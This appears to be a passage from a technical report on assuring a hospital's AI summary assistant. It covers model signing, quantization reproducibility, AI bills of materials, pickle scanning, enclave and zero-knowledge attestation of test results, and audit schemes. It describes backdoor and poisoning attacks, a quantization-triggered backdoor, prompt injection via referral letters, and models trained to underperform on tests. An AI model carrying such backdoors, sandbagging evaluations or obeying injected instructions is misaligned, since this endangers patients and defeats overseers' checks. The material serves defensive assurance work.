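A gatekeeper can give strong guarantees if rejecting some harmless requests is acceptable. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which admits a small program to the core of an operating system only if it can prove that the program is safe. A runtime monitor instead blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it. Cautious rules can reject many safe systems, though. Among all possible versions of some very simple systems, a crude safety rule admitted 72% of the safe ones when the systems had three states, but only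 47% when they had five.

The hospital's assistant needs to do very little, so the supplier can restrict it tightly. If the connector to the record system accepts only two commands, "read this patient's notes" and "create a new draft", a reviewer can read the code for both and confirm that neither changes an existing entry. This reasoning does not depend on the model's weights or output, so it holds even if the model has been jailbroken or contains a backdoor that no test could detect.

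The supplier can protect other patients' notes in a similar way. If the application takes the patient's identity from the doctor's login session and ignores any name or number the model gives it, a hidden instruction in a referral letter can't make the connector fetch another patient's record. The index of notes needs the same restriction, or the search step might retrieve another patient's notes before the model runs.

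These proofs assume that the assistant has no other route to the records. The library bug described earlier would provide one, because a malicious weights file could run its own code on the server and bypass the connector. The hospital should also enforce the limits inside the record system, by giving the assistant an account without permission to overwrite anything. An attacker who took over the assistant's server would still have only that account, unless the server also held other passwords.

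Ordinary code can also deal with some of the model's mistakes. Nobody can prove that the model will never omit an allergy, but the application can copy the allergy list from the patient's record into every summary without involving the model. It can also hold back any draft whose medication list includes a name that is not in the notes. The supplier could then prove that every recorded allergy reaches the draft and that no saved medication list contains a name missing from the notes. These measures would still miss an allergy that nobody recorded, a wrong dose, or a medicine that the notes mention only because a doctor stopped it.

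## What can be attested about the components of an AI system?

The supplier's proofs about the connector apply only to the code it reviewed, so the hospital needs assurance that its server has the same code and model. Signatures can provide this for every file in the assistant. Developers can also sign records of how they made a model and publish a list of what went into it, but most public models come with few such records. A model with complete records may still contain a backdoor, and for some kinds of model there is a proof that no practical test can find one, even with full access to the weights.

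### How a developer signs a model

A model usually comes as a set of files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If the publisher signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole set with one signature. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends it and explains the process in more detail in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025):

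1. A program computes a hash of every file. It can split very large files and hash the parts in parallel.
2. It puts the hashes into a list, called a manifest, in a standard form.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a private key that it keeps for years or through Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity. A thief who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it.
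4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, the signature also goes into a public log called Rekor. A publisher that watches the log can notice signatures that somebody else has made in its name.
5. Before loading the model, the hospital's server checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

For a Sigstore signature, the server also checks the signer's certificate and the log entry, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

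CoSAI wants the publisher to sign the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and release. It wants the buyer to verify the signature after downloading the model, and ideally again just before loading it into memory.

The buyer also has to decide whose signature to accept, since an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected signer's identity as an input. The format also accepts bare keys and certificates that signers issue to themselves. A valid signature then shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the files, and the buyer needs some other way to find out who that is.

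A valid signature from a known publisher is strong evidence that the files came from that publisher and that nobody has changed them since they were signed. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It also claims in its paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which seems wrong, because if a signed model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the signature is evidence that the flaw came from the publisher.

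Signing is already practical on a large scale. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

### When the signed file is not the file that runs

The hospital's server may not have enough memory for the original weights. Many users with this problem run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to about 5 when most weights take roughly 4 bits instead of 16. Someone outside the developer's organization usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it because its hash is different.

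Whoever makes a quantized copy of a model can sign it, even if they added a backdoor while making it. To connect the copy to the signed original, a third party has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to do this. One reason is that the file format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which can affect rounding and so change the stored weights.

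The missing information can sometimes be worked out. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After adding two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on one type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with a negligible loss of quality. Debian, a version of Linux, made over 96% of its packages reproducible after a decade of engineering, so the reproducibility of quantized models could probably improve a great deal.

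The hospital's supplier can avoid most of the problem by converting the signed weights itself and recording the settings. Its letter can then give the hashes of the signed and converted weights and explain how to produce the second set from the first.

An exact match still wouldn't protect the hospital from an attack that Liu and Tsai say their method doesn't cover. The attacker designs the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantization. Nobody tampers with the conversion, and anyone can repeat it, but tests on the original model don't reveal the problem. The supplier therefore has to test the quantized file that the hospital will run.

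### Signed records of training and release

A developer can sign statements about a model's history as well as its files. CoSAI divides these statements into claims about how the model was made and from which inputs, and claims about other properties, such as its score on a test. A buyer who discovers that a claim was false can stop trusting the signer, but false claims may be hard to detect if only the developer saw the training run.

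The training records that Tan and colleagues propose would cover the data, code and environment, the run's start and end times, and a checksum of its logs. They also propose an automatic gate. If a model from a public site has no identifiable signer and comes in a format that can run code when it loads, the gate would scan the file, quarantine it, and record which claims are missing and how to remedy that. If the organisation can load the file in an isolated environment and the file tries to contact an outside server, the gate would block it.

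Missing claims therefore lead to a delay rather than outright rejection. That is sensible while so many models lack them, but somebody has to review the quarantined files. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often a simulated attack triggers at least one rule. A gate that quarantined every unsigned file could do well on this measure without recognising any attack, so their plan to count false alarms on clean files is just as important.

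*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that makes training records harder to falsify. It works alongside the software that runs each stage, from preparing data to deploying the model, and hashes the stage's inputs and outputs. Each stage runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor, which signs the record with its own key. Each record includes the hashes of the earlier records it depends on, so a verifier can trace a model back to its datasets. The system stores the records in a log that accepts new entries but makes changes to old ones detectable.

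The researchers tested the system while fine-tuning two kinds of fairly small model, one that analyses text and one that ranks search results. It added less than 8% overhead to training, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. These are preliminary measurements of speed. The researchers argue that the design resists tampering but did not report attacking it. They also assume that the secure hardware works and that the log's operators are honest. Protection was still incomplete for the graphics processors that do most of the computation in training a large language model.

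Such records are most useful after somebody finds a flaw. If a dataset turns out to contain wrong dosing advice, a developer with complete records can identify every model trained on it. With similar records, Estonia could have learned sooner that its identity cards contained Infineon's faulty library. But a dataset's hash only identifies the dataset, so somebody still has to read the data to find the wrong advice.

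### Lists of ingredients

An SBOM lists some of the same information. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, has published a voluntary set of minimum fields for AI systems, to be used in addition to the ordinary software fields. The table shows some fields that would matter to the hospital.

| Subject | Fields | Use to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
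| Model | Name, version, producer, hash, known limitations, models it derives from | Identifies the weights and any base model |
| Dataset | Origin, hash, content, processing steps, sensitivity, licence | Helps find models trained on data that later proves faulty |
| Whole system | Components, data flows, outside services, intended use | Shows where notes and letters enter the model |
| Security | Controls, certifications, links to databases of known vulnerabilities | Gives a place to look for flaws |

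Most public models don't come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to produce these lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Fields that describe the model's training, evaluation, limitations and ethical issues were only 20% complete on average, and 39% of the lists named a dataset.

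Even 54 is a generous score, because the tool gives 20 points for basic fields such as the list's serial number and format version. Every list had these fields, and no model scored below 46. The tool also gives points for filled-in fields even if the entries are wrong. But it may have missed information that a developer published elsewhere.

Less popular models seem to have worse documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at 1.9 million models on the same site, without requiring a minimum number of downloads, and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets. The two studies may not have counted declarations the same way, so popularity may not explain the whole difference.

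Even with a complete list, the hospital would not know which flaws the model has, because models and datasets have no equivalent of the CVE list that can be searched by hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes a field for links to vulnerability databases, but the link may only lead to the developer's own security page. The group also acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and must be connected to scanners and security advisories.

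Readers also can't predict a model's behaviour from its components. Two developers can train on the same data with different settings and get models that fail on different notes. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* found in October 2025 that the two main SBOM formats had no proper fields for some of the most useful security evidence, such as whether a file can run code as it loads and how the model behaved in tests.

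### Scanning model files for malicious code

Some model files can run malicious code when they are loaded, before the model produces any output. Python's pickle format stores data together with instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can add a call that downloads a program or copies passwords when someone loads the file, and the model may work normally afterwards.

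A scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and looks for dangerous ones. If it works from a list of forbidden functions, an attacker can look for an unlisted function that does the same job. A scanner may also read a file differently from the program that loads it. For example, a loader may run the first few instructions of a damaged file before it reaches the damage and stops. If the scanner treats that file as unreadable and reports no threat, it misses any attack in those instructions. The claim that a scan found nothing is therefore weak unless the supplier states the scanner's name and version and how the scanner handles files it can't read.

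A more reliable approach is to accept only formats that cannot store such instructions. Safetensors, a common alternative to pickle, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. The supplier can attest that every weights file is in this format, and the hospital can easily check this. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a buyer might enforce.

Even then, the package may include separate program files that the loader runs, and a data-only file can exploit a bug in the loader, such as the one in the hospital's library. The supplier should attest to the format, the absence of extra code and the repaired version of the library together.

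### Backdoors in the weights

A model file that contains only numbers can still hold a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour is in the weights. Tan and colleagues accept that inspecting a file without running the model cannot reliably find a subtle backdoor.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers, sometimes just by publishing poisoned documents on websites that the developer later collects as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents this takes. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text. About 250 such documents were enough to make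 models of every size tested produce gibberish when given the trigger.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. A developer could therefore truthfully attest that "99.99% of our training data came from trusted sources" even if the rest included many more poisoned documents than an attacker needs. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study does not show whether so few documents could plant a subtler behaviour, such as leaving out allergies, in a much larger model.

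Finding a backdoor can be harder than planting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In the first, a tester can send inputs to a model and see its answers but cannot inspect the model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an ordinary classifier. The classifier gives the answer the attacker wants if part of the input is a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key, and behaves normally otherwise. A tester who found a triggering input would have forged a signature, so the backdoor is undetectable as long as the signature scheme is secure.

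Someone who could read that model might notice the signature check. The second result covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only for a simple kind of network in which training begins by choosing some weights at random. The attacker instead chooses those weights with a secret pattern and otherwise follows the normal procedure. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from honest ones. The proof assumes that computers can't solve a certain mathematical problem, related to those used in modern encryption, in a reasonable time.

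Nobody has shown that the second method works on a large language model, which has a different design and a much more complicated training process. The theorem also allows for some backdoors to be detectable, and an attacker who uses crude methods may well leave traces that a tool can find. But a supplier whose detector finds nothing can't conclude that there is no backdoor without assuming something about the attacker.

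A detector's error rates help only if that assumption holds. Suppose one base model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1%, and a flagged model has only a 15% chance. These figures depend on the 90% detection rate, which researchers can measure only on backdoors they know about, usually ones they planted themselves. The detector may miss many more backdoors made by an attacker who has studied it.

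Liu and Tsai looked for tampering in a quantized file by comparing it with a fresh copy, allowing for the small differences that legitimate conversions produce. Their statistics could detect changes spread evenly through the file once these affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but missed a targeted edit to the embeddings, the numbers that represent individual tokens. Rebuilding the file exactly and comparing every byte would have exposed both kinds of tampering. For a backdoor that was already in the original weights, there is no clean reference copy to compare against.

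### A base model that somebody else trained

The hospital's supplier is both a buyer and a maker of models, because it downloaded the base model and then fine-tuned it on discharge summaries. It can attest to its own work, but it can only pass on what the base model's publisher has stated about earlier stages.

| Stage | What the supplier can attest itself | What it can only pass on |
|---|---|---|
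| Training the base model | Nothing about the training data | The publisher's account of the data and method |
| Obtaining the base weights | The files match the publisher's signature and contain no executable code | The publisher's explanation of known limitations |
| Fine-tuning | The data, code, settings and resulting hash | The origin of any data it bought |
| Quantization | The settings and both hashes, if it did the conversion | Another party's description, if it did not |
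| Testing | The results for the finished build | The publisher's results for the base model |

The supplier should keep the two columns apart in its letter. It can truthfully write "the publisher states that it filtered the training data", but it doesn't know enough to write "the training data are free of poison". The supplier can still run its own tests on the base model and choose a publisher that signs its releases and answers flaw reports.

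A fine-tuned model can inherit flaws from its base model because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The supplier's discharge summaries are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger phrase, so fine-tuning on them does not directly train the model to ignore it. An ordinary weakness may shrink or disappear if the new data contain many relevant examples, such as long notes with allergies near the end. Earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning can also weaken the base model's safety training, so the new model may have flaws that the base model did not.

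When somebody reports a flaw in the base model, the supplier therefore can't say straight away whether the assistant has it. In VEX terms, the accurate status is "under investigation" until the supplier has tried the reported prompts and close variants on its own build.

The supplier first has to hear about the report and recognise that it applies. This is harder when several organisations have modified the model in turn. For example, the supplier might have started from a medical model that another company had fine-tuned from a third party's model. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face name a base model. Some of the others will have been trained from scratch, but any that were not can't be linked to warnings about the models they were built from.

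CoSAI proposes that each new version's signature refer to the signed models it came from, so that a buyer can trace the version's full history. The hospital's contract could require this. It could also require the supplier to follow security notices for the version and all the models it came from, and to test the assistant for each reported flaw within a set number of days.

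## How can an outsider check a developer's claim without being given the model?

The hospital can rerun its supplier's tests because it has the model's files on its own servers. Suppose a rival supplier offers an assistant only as an online service, treats the weights as a trade secret, and claims that the assistant left out no recorded allergy in 3,000 test summaries. The hospital could get evidence for this claim without seeing the weights. A secure enclave can run the test and sign the result, which adds little to the running time on recent hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can establish the result mathematically, but proving a single pass through a language model takes minutes. Either method can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The hospital would still need other safeguards, because the supplier could have chosen an easy test, discarded earlier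 failures or switched models afterwards.

### Who proves and who verifies

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles. The prover has the model and makes the claim, and the verifier wants to know whether the claim is true. An initiator asks the prover to run the test and passes the evidence to the verifier. A trusted authority supplies reference values, the hashes that an honest set-up should produce. Here the rival supplier is the prover and the hospital is the verifier. A laboratory could be the initiator, and the reference values would come from the chipmakers and from whoever published the testing program.

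The supplier can run the test once and any number of hospitals can check the evidence, because the verifier doesn't have to take part in the test. Ordinary hardware attestation reports which software a machine loaded. Property attestation also reports what that software measured, such as a test score, and ties the measurement to the hashes of the model and the data.

### How an enclave signs a test result

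With an enclave, the test of the rival assistant would go roughly like this:

1. The supplier's server starts an enclave containing a testing program that the hospital has approved. The processor computes a hash of the program.
2. The hospital sends a request that names the test and includes a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The enclave loads the model and the test notes into protected memory and computes a hash of each.
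4. The testing program generates the 3,000 summaries, compares each one with the allergies in the notes and counts the omissions.
5. The enclave puts the name of the test, the challenge, the hashes and the count into a report. The processor's security system signs it with a key that other software on the server cannot read.
6. The hospital checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and looks for its own challenge, which shows that the report is not an old one. It then compares the hashes of the testing program and the notes with the reference values.

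If everything matches, the hospital knows that the model with that hash left out that many allergies on those notes. The hospital does not learn the model's weights.

The supplier controls everything on the server outside the enclave, including the operating system. It could load a testing program that always reports zero omissions, but that program would have a different hash. The hospital therefore has to read the approved program or trust somebody who has.

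### From training data to large language models

Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) introduced property attestation for machine learning in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*. It is meant to let a developer show that its training data has a required make-up, such as a certain proportion of women, without revealing the data. They thought enclaves would be hard to deploy, so they tried two other methods.

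The first method, which needs less computation, infers the proportion from the model. The verifier trains many models, some on data with the required proportion and some on other data, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their first-layer weights. This can wrongly accept or reject too many models. The second method splits the training data into two random-looking shares and sends them to servers run by separate companies, which jointly check the proportion and retrain the model. Duddu and colleagues proposed starting with the first method and keeping the second for appeals and spot checks. The first method would not help the hospital, because the verifier needs the model's weights.

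A year later, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) moved the measurements into an enclave, on chips that could run and train models there efficiently. It can attest to a dataset's make-up, a training run, a test result or a single answer. A verifier can also combine these attestations, for example to establish that an answer came from a model with a certain accuracy. The verifier keeps a list of which enclave programs may attest to which properties, so a program approved for measuring accuracy can't also certify fairness.

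Laminator added at most 0.35% to the running time of tests and 0.32% to that of training, according to *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, one of the researchers. But the largest model in the experiments had only 14.7 million parameters, and the system could not use a GPU, which a large language model needs to run at a reasonable speed.

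PAL\*M, published in January 2026, extends the method to language models. It runs the testing program in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU that has its own protected mode. The evidence includes the GPU's signed report on its firmware and settings, so a verifier can tell if the supplier used an unprotected GPU.

Large datasets often stay on a disk that the supplier controls, so the supplier could show the enclave one version of the data for hashing and another during training. To prevent this, PAL\*M measures each record when the program reads it. Training reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order.

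For example, suppose three records become the numbers 7, 12 and 5, and the prime is 101. The product is 420 in any order, and dividing it by 101 leaves a remainder of 16. If somebody alters the second record and its number becomes 13, the product is 455 and the remainder is 51. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find altered records that give the same remainder. It also includes each record's position when computing that record's number, so the supplier can't swap records without changing the result.

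### What the enclave costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the share of total running time spent on attestation. They used language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, except in the training experiment, which used GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million.

| Task | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 0.93–2.46% | 7.69–11.24% |
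| A translation test | 0.13–0.40% | 0.17–0.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Measuring the make-up of a dataset | 0.02% | 42.50% |

Measuring a record on disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds, whatever the task. That adds little when the model spends several seconds translating the record, but a lot when the program needs only about 4 milliseconds to process it. The percentages are shares of the total time, so 42.5% means that measurement made the job take 74% longer. They exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline was the same job run in the same protected machine without the measurements.

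In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary hardware with an enclave that had no GPU. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens to run in the enclave, about 48 times as much as on an ordinary GPU, and produced 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. They expect a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Even the slow version might be good enough for a single test. Generating 3,000 summaries of 300 tokens each would take less than six days and cost about $52. The same enclave would be of little use on the wards, where a doctor would wait nearly three minutes for each summary.

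Memory is a more serious limit. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues stored its weights in 4 bits each. The 4-bit version scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Their system can attest that the smaller model came from the larger one, and they suggest that a provider could then test the smaller model as an approximation and deploy the larger one. Such a test is weak evidence about the larger model's flaws, because two versions with a shared origin do not necessarily omit the same allergies.

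PAL\*M's protected GPU has 94 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 47 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Larger models would have to be compressed or spread over several GPUs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one job in April 2025, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would be able to.

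### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. The hospital sends an input, and the supplier returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. To prove a test score, the supplier would have to prove every answer this way and prove that it had counted the failures correctly.

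*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time. Each proof shows that a layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights, and a chain of hashes links each layer's proof to the next. A supplier that ran a cheaper model could not produce valid proofs for all the layers. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts the chance that a false set of proofs passes at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The verifier has to check every layer to get this guarantee, because a supplier that knew which layers would be skipped could tamper with them.

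The proofs cover a slightly altered model. Some of its functions are hard to express in the arithmetic that the proofs use, so Wang replaces them with tables of 65,536 precomputed values. The change made no measurable difference to how well the models predicted text.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs:

| System | Model size | Time to prove one pass |
|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes (projected) |
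| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes, plus 16 minutes for commitments |
| A compiler by Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 44 minutes per token |

Wang measured complete layers only in much smaller models and projected the first figure from those measurements. The shorter zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last two rows come from *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider really runs. The systems used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

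At the faster zkLLM rate, proving one pass for each of 500 multiple-choice questions would take 54 hours. PAL\*M's enclave ran the whole MMLU test on a slightly larger model in less than nine minutes, including attestation.

Longer answers take longer to prove, because a language model normally makes one pass for each token it writes. *DiFR* cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would need 18 days of proving and another 23 days of commitments. This is probably too pessimistic, because a supplier should be able to reuse its commitment to the weights, and one pass over a finished text can recompute the model's prediction at every position. If one 6.5-minute proof were enough for each summary, the hospital's 3,000 summaries would take about 13 days on one machine. That is possible for an important test but much too slow for daily use.

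Checking a proof is much quicker. The hospital could verify the 7-billion-parameter zkLLM proof in 2.36 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a lighter method whose proof takes milliseconds to prepare and 12 milliseconds to verify. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights and internal values, so each check would reveal part of the supplier's secret.

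The enclave also protects patient confidentiality better. Wang's method hides the weights from the hospital, but the supplier still sees the patient's notes, as it would with any online service. With an enclave, the hospital can encrypt the notes so that only the program inside can read them.

### Choosing the test and counting every run

A genuine signature on a test result does not show whether the test was any good. The supplier might have chosen 3,000 short notes in which the allergies come first. The testing program could also fail to recognise an omission, and the enclave would still sign the count. In Laminator, the hardware attests to the calculation, and a separate trusted certifier has to vouch for the quality of the test data.

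The hospital can choose the notes itself and keep them secret. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the hospital checks the enclave's report before sending the encrypted notes. The supplier sends its weights the same way, so neither sees the other's data. The hospital's testing program runs in a restricted environment and returns only a single combined result, because a malicious program could otherwise copy the weights into its output. This means nobody learns which summaries failed, and the supplier needs to know that to make a repair. The hospital could release a few failed cases after the test, but it should then use new notes for the next test.

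A secret test doesn't stop the supplier from repeating a run until it gets the result it wants. As with retesting altered builds, enough attempts will probably produce a clean run by luck, and the enclave's signature on that run will be valid.

Schnabl and colleagues publish test results in a public log. A log exposes discarded runs only if the supplier has to enter each run before it starts. Otherwise, the supplier could leave out the failures. The hospital's challenges can serve the same purpose if the hospital issues one for each permitted run, accepts only one report for each, and counts any unanswered challenge as a failure. Ordinary crashes would cause some missing reports, so the contract should say when the supplier may try again. If the supplier had its own copy of the notes, it could also practise outside the enclave, where no log would record the attempts.

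A model could also behave differently because it recognises the test. Petrie and colleagues call it a "very difficult open problem" to make tests reliable when a developer may have trained its model to underperform on them. Such training could hide a dangerous ability. The developer could try to prove that it did no such training, but this would be hard without revealing how it trained the model. An enclave does not solve this problem, because it measures only the behaviour the model shows.

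### Is the hospital using the model that passed?

The supplier could pass the test with one model and then serve its customers a cheaper one. To prevent this, the service itself has to run in an enclave. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave computes the hash of the model it loads, compares it with the hash in the published test result, and stops if they differ. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test result.

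Signing a single answer can be slow. With PAL\*M, one answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 43 seconds, compared with 15 seconds without attestation. Nearly all the extra time went on hashing, mostly of the model. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds, compared with 227 without attestation, because PAL\*M hashed the model only once. A hospital service would presumably keep the model loaded all day, so the extra time per summary should be small.

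A matching model hash is not enough if the supplier has changed something around the model. A new instruction such as "keep summaries under 100 words" could cause omissions without altering the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* therefore has the enclave attest the instructions and scoring rules too. For each grant application, its design records the hash of the original document, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, the version of the model and rules, and the output. The hospital could use similar records to investigate a missing allergy. If the hash of the text the model read did not match the hash of the patient's full notes, the software had lost or altered part of the notes before the model ran.

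*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends attestation to the actions of AI agents. Before an agent starts, the system lists the actions its task should require. A monitor in the enclave blocks any action that isn't on the list and records each decision. Several regulators can check the record without seeing the model's weights, and attestation adds less than 1% to the running time. For the hospital, the list might allow the assistant to read one patient's notes and save a draft. A signed record of these actions would be fairly easy to interpret. But the system also uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law, and the signature shows the model's verdict but not whether it was correct.

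### If somebody breaks the enclave

Someone who obtained an enclave's signing key could sign any score for any model without running a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on enclaves published between 2021 and 2025. These include side channels, where an attacker learns secrets from effects such as timing, and memory aliasing, where two addresses refer to the same memory location. Once such a weakness is known, verifiers can reject reports from affected versions, because each report identifies the firmware and software that were running. The hospital would also have to reconsider earlier reports it had accepted from those versions.

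Physical access to the machine is a particular concern. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory or swapping the GPU, and Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues do consider physical attackers, but rely on encrypted memory to stop them. When the supplier owns the server, excluding physical attacks leaves out the attacker who matters most to the hospital, because the supplier can open the case and has a reason to want a good score.

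The supplier could instead run the test in a cloud company's data centre, where neither the supplier nor the hospital can touch the machine. The hospital would then have to trust the cloud company. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, that company is Amazon, which also makes the enclave technology. The researchers suggest repeating the test on enclaves from several makers, so that each verifier can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off but puts the weights at more risk, since a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

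Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for finding flaws in security protocols. It confirmed that an attacker who controls the server's other software cannot forge evidence or replay an old report without the verifier noticing. The proof depends on several assumptions, including that the processor and GPU work as their makers describe.

Petrie and colleagues propose stronger hardware, with each AI chip in a sealed enclosure alongside a second processor that verifies how the chip is used. The enclosure would erase the signing key if anyone tried to open it. They want the design to be open to inspection and to withstand attacks by governments, but acknowledge that it still needs substantial research and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

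### Letting an auditor see the model

The supplier could also give an independent auditor access to the model under a confidentiality agreement. The hospital would then have to trust the auditor's honesty and skill, but the auditor could investigate much more than a fixed test covers.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Auditor with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Protected hardware, plus a small overhead for common tasks | Minutes or more of computing for each pass | Skilled people's time |
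| What the hospital must trust | The chipmakers, and whoever can reach the machine | The cryptography and the software that implements it | The auditor |
| What the supplier reveals | Hashes and results, unless the enclave fails | A commitment and the results | Whatever the auditor is allowed to see |
| What it can find | Failures that the chosen test covers | Failures that the chosen test covers | Unexpected failures as well |

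An auditor who notices that the assistant omits allergies from long notes can write more long notes and look for the cause. With access to the weights, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, which may reveal problems that its answers don't. In principle, an enclave could run a program that examines this activity, but somebody would have to decide in advance what the program should look for, without seeing the model. The auditor can also ask the engineers about results that the supplier left out.

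But an auditor's report is hard for others to check, and it describes only the model the auditor saw, which the supplier might replace the next day. An enclave is better at detecting such a change because it can check the model's hash every time the service starts. The hospital could therefore ask for both. The auditor would look for flaws, help choose the test and record the model's hash, and the service would run in an enclave that accepts only that model. The auditor would have to approve a new hash whenever the supplier wanted to update the model.

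## What do today's AI certificates and audits cover?

The hospital might not need to hire an auditor if its supplier already has a certificate, depending on what the certificate covers. Most AI schemes in use or planned in late 2026 examine how a company manages its AI, and few require tests of what the product does. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closest to a test for known flaws because it requires technical tests at least every quarter. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to deal with known risks, but most suppliers will assess their own systems, and these rules may not apply to the hospital's assistant.

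The schemes are easier to compare using a single flaw as an example. Suppose the assistant's connector still has permission to overwrite records, and an instruction hidden in a referral letter can make the assistant replace a patient's medication list. This flaw is on the list of known flaws that the hospital and the supplier agreed on. The hospital wants to know whether a certificate or audit would have revealed the flaw before it deployed the assistant on the wards.

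| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How often | Must anyone test for known flaws? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Certification body | Yearly visits, full reassessment every three years | No, the company sets its own test criteria | Usually the certificate and its scope |
| AIUC-1 | Management and behaviour | Approved auditors and testers | Controls yearly, tests at least quarterly | Yes, for types of flaw such as prompt injection | Usually the fact of certification |
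| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design, testing and documents | Usually the supplier itself | Before sale and after a substantial change | Yes, for known and foreseeable risks | A database entry for most listed uses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | No | A summary and a redacted report |
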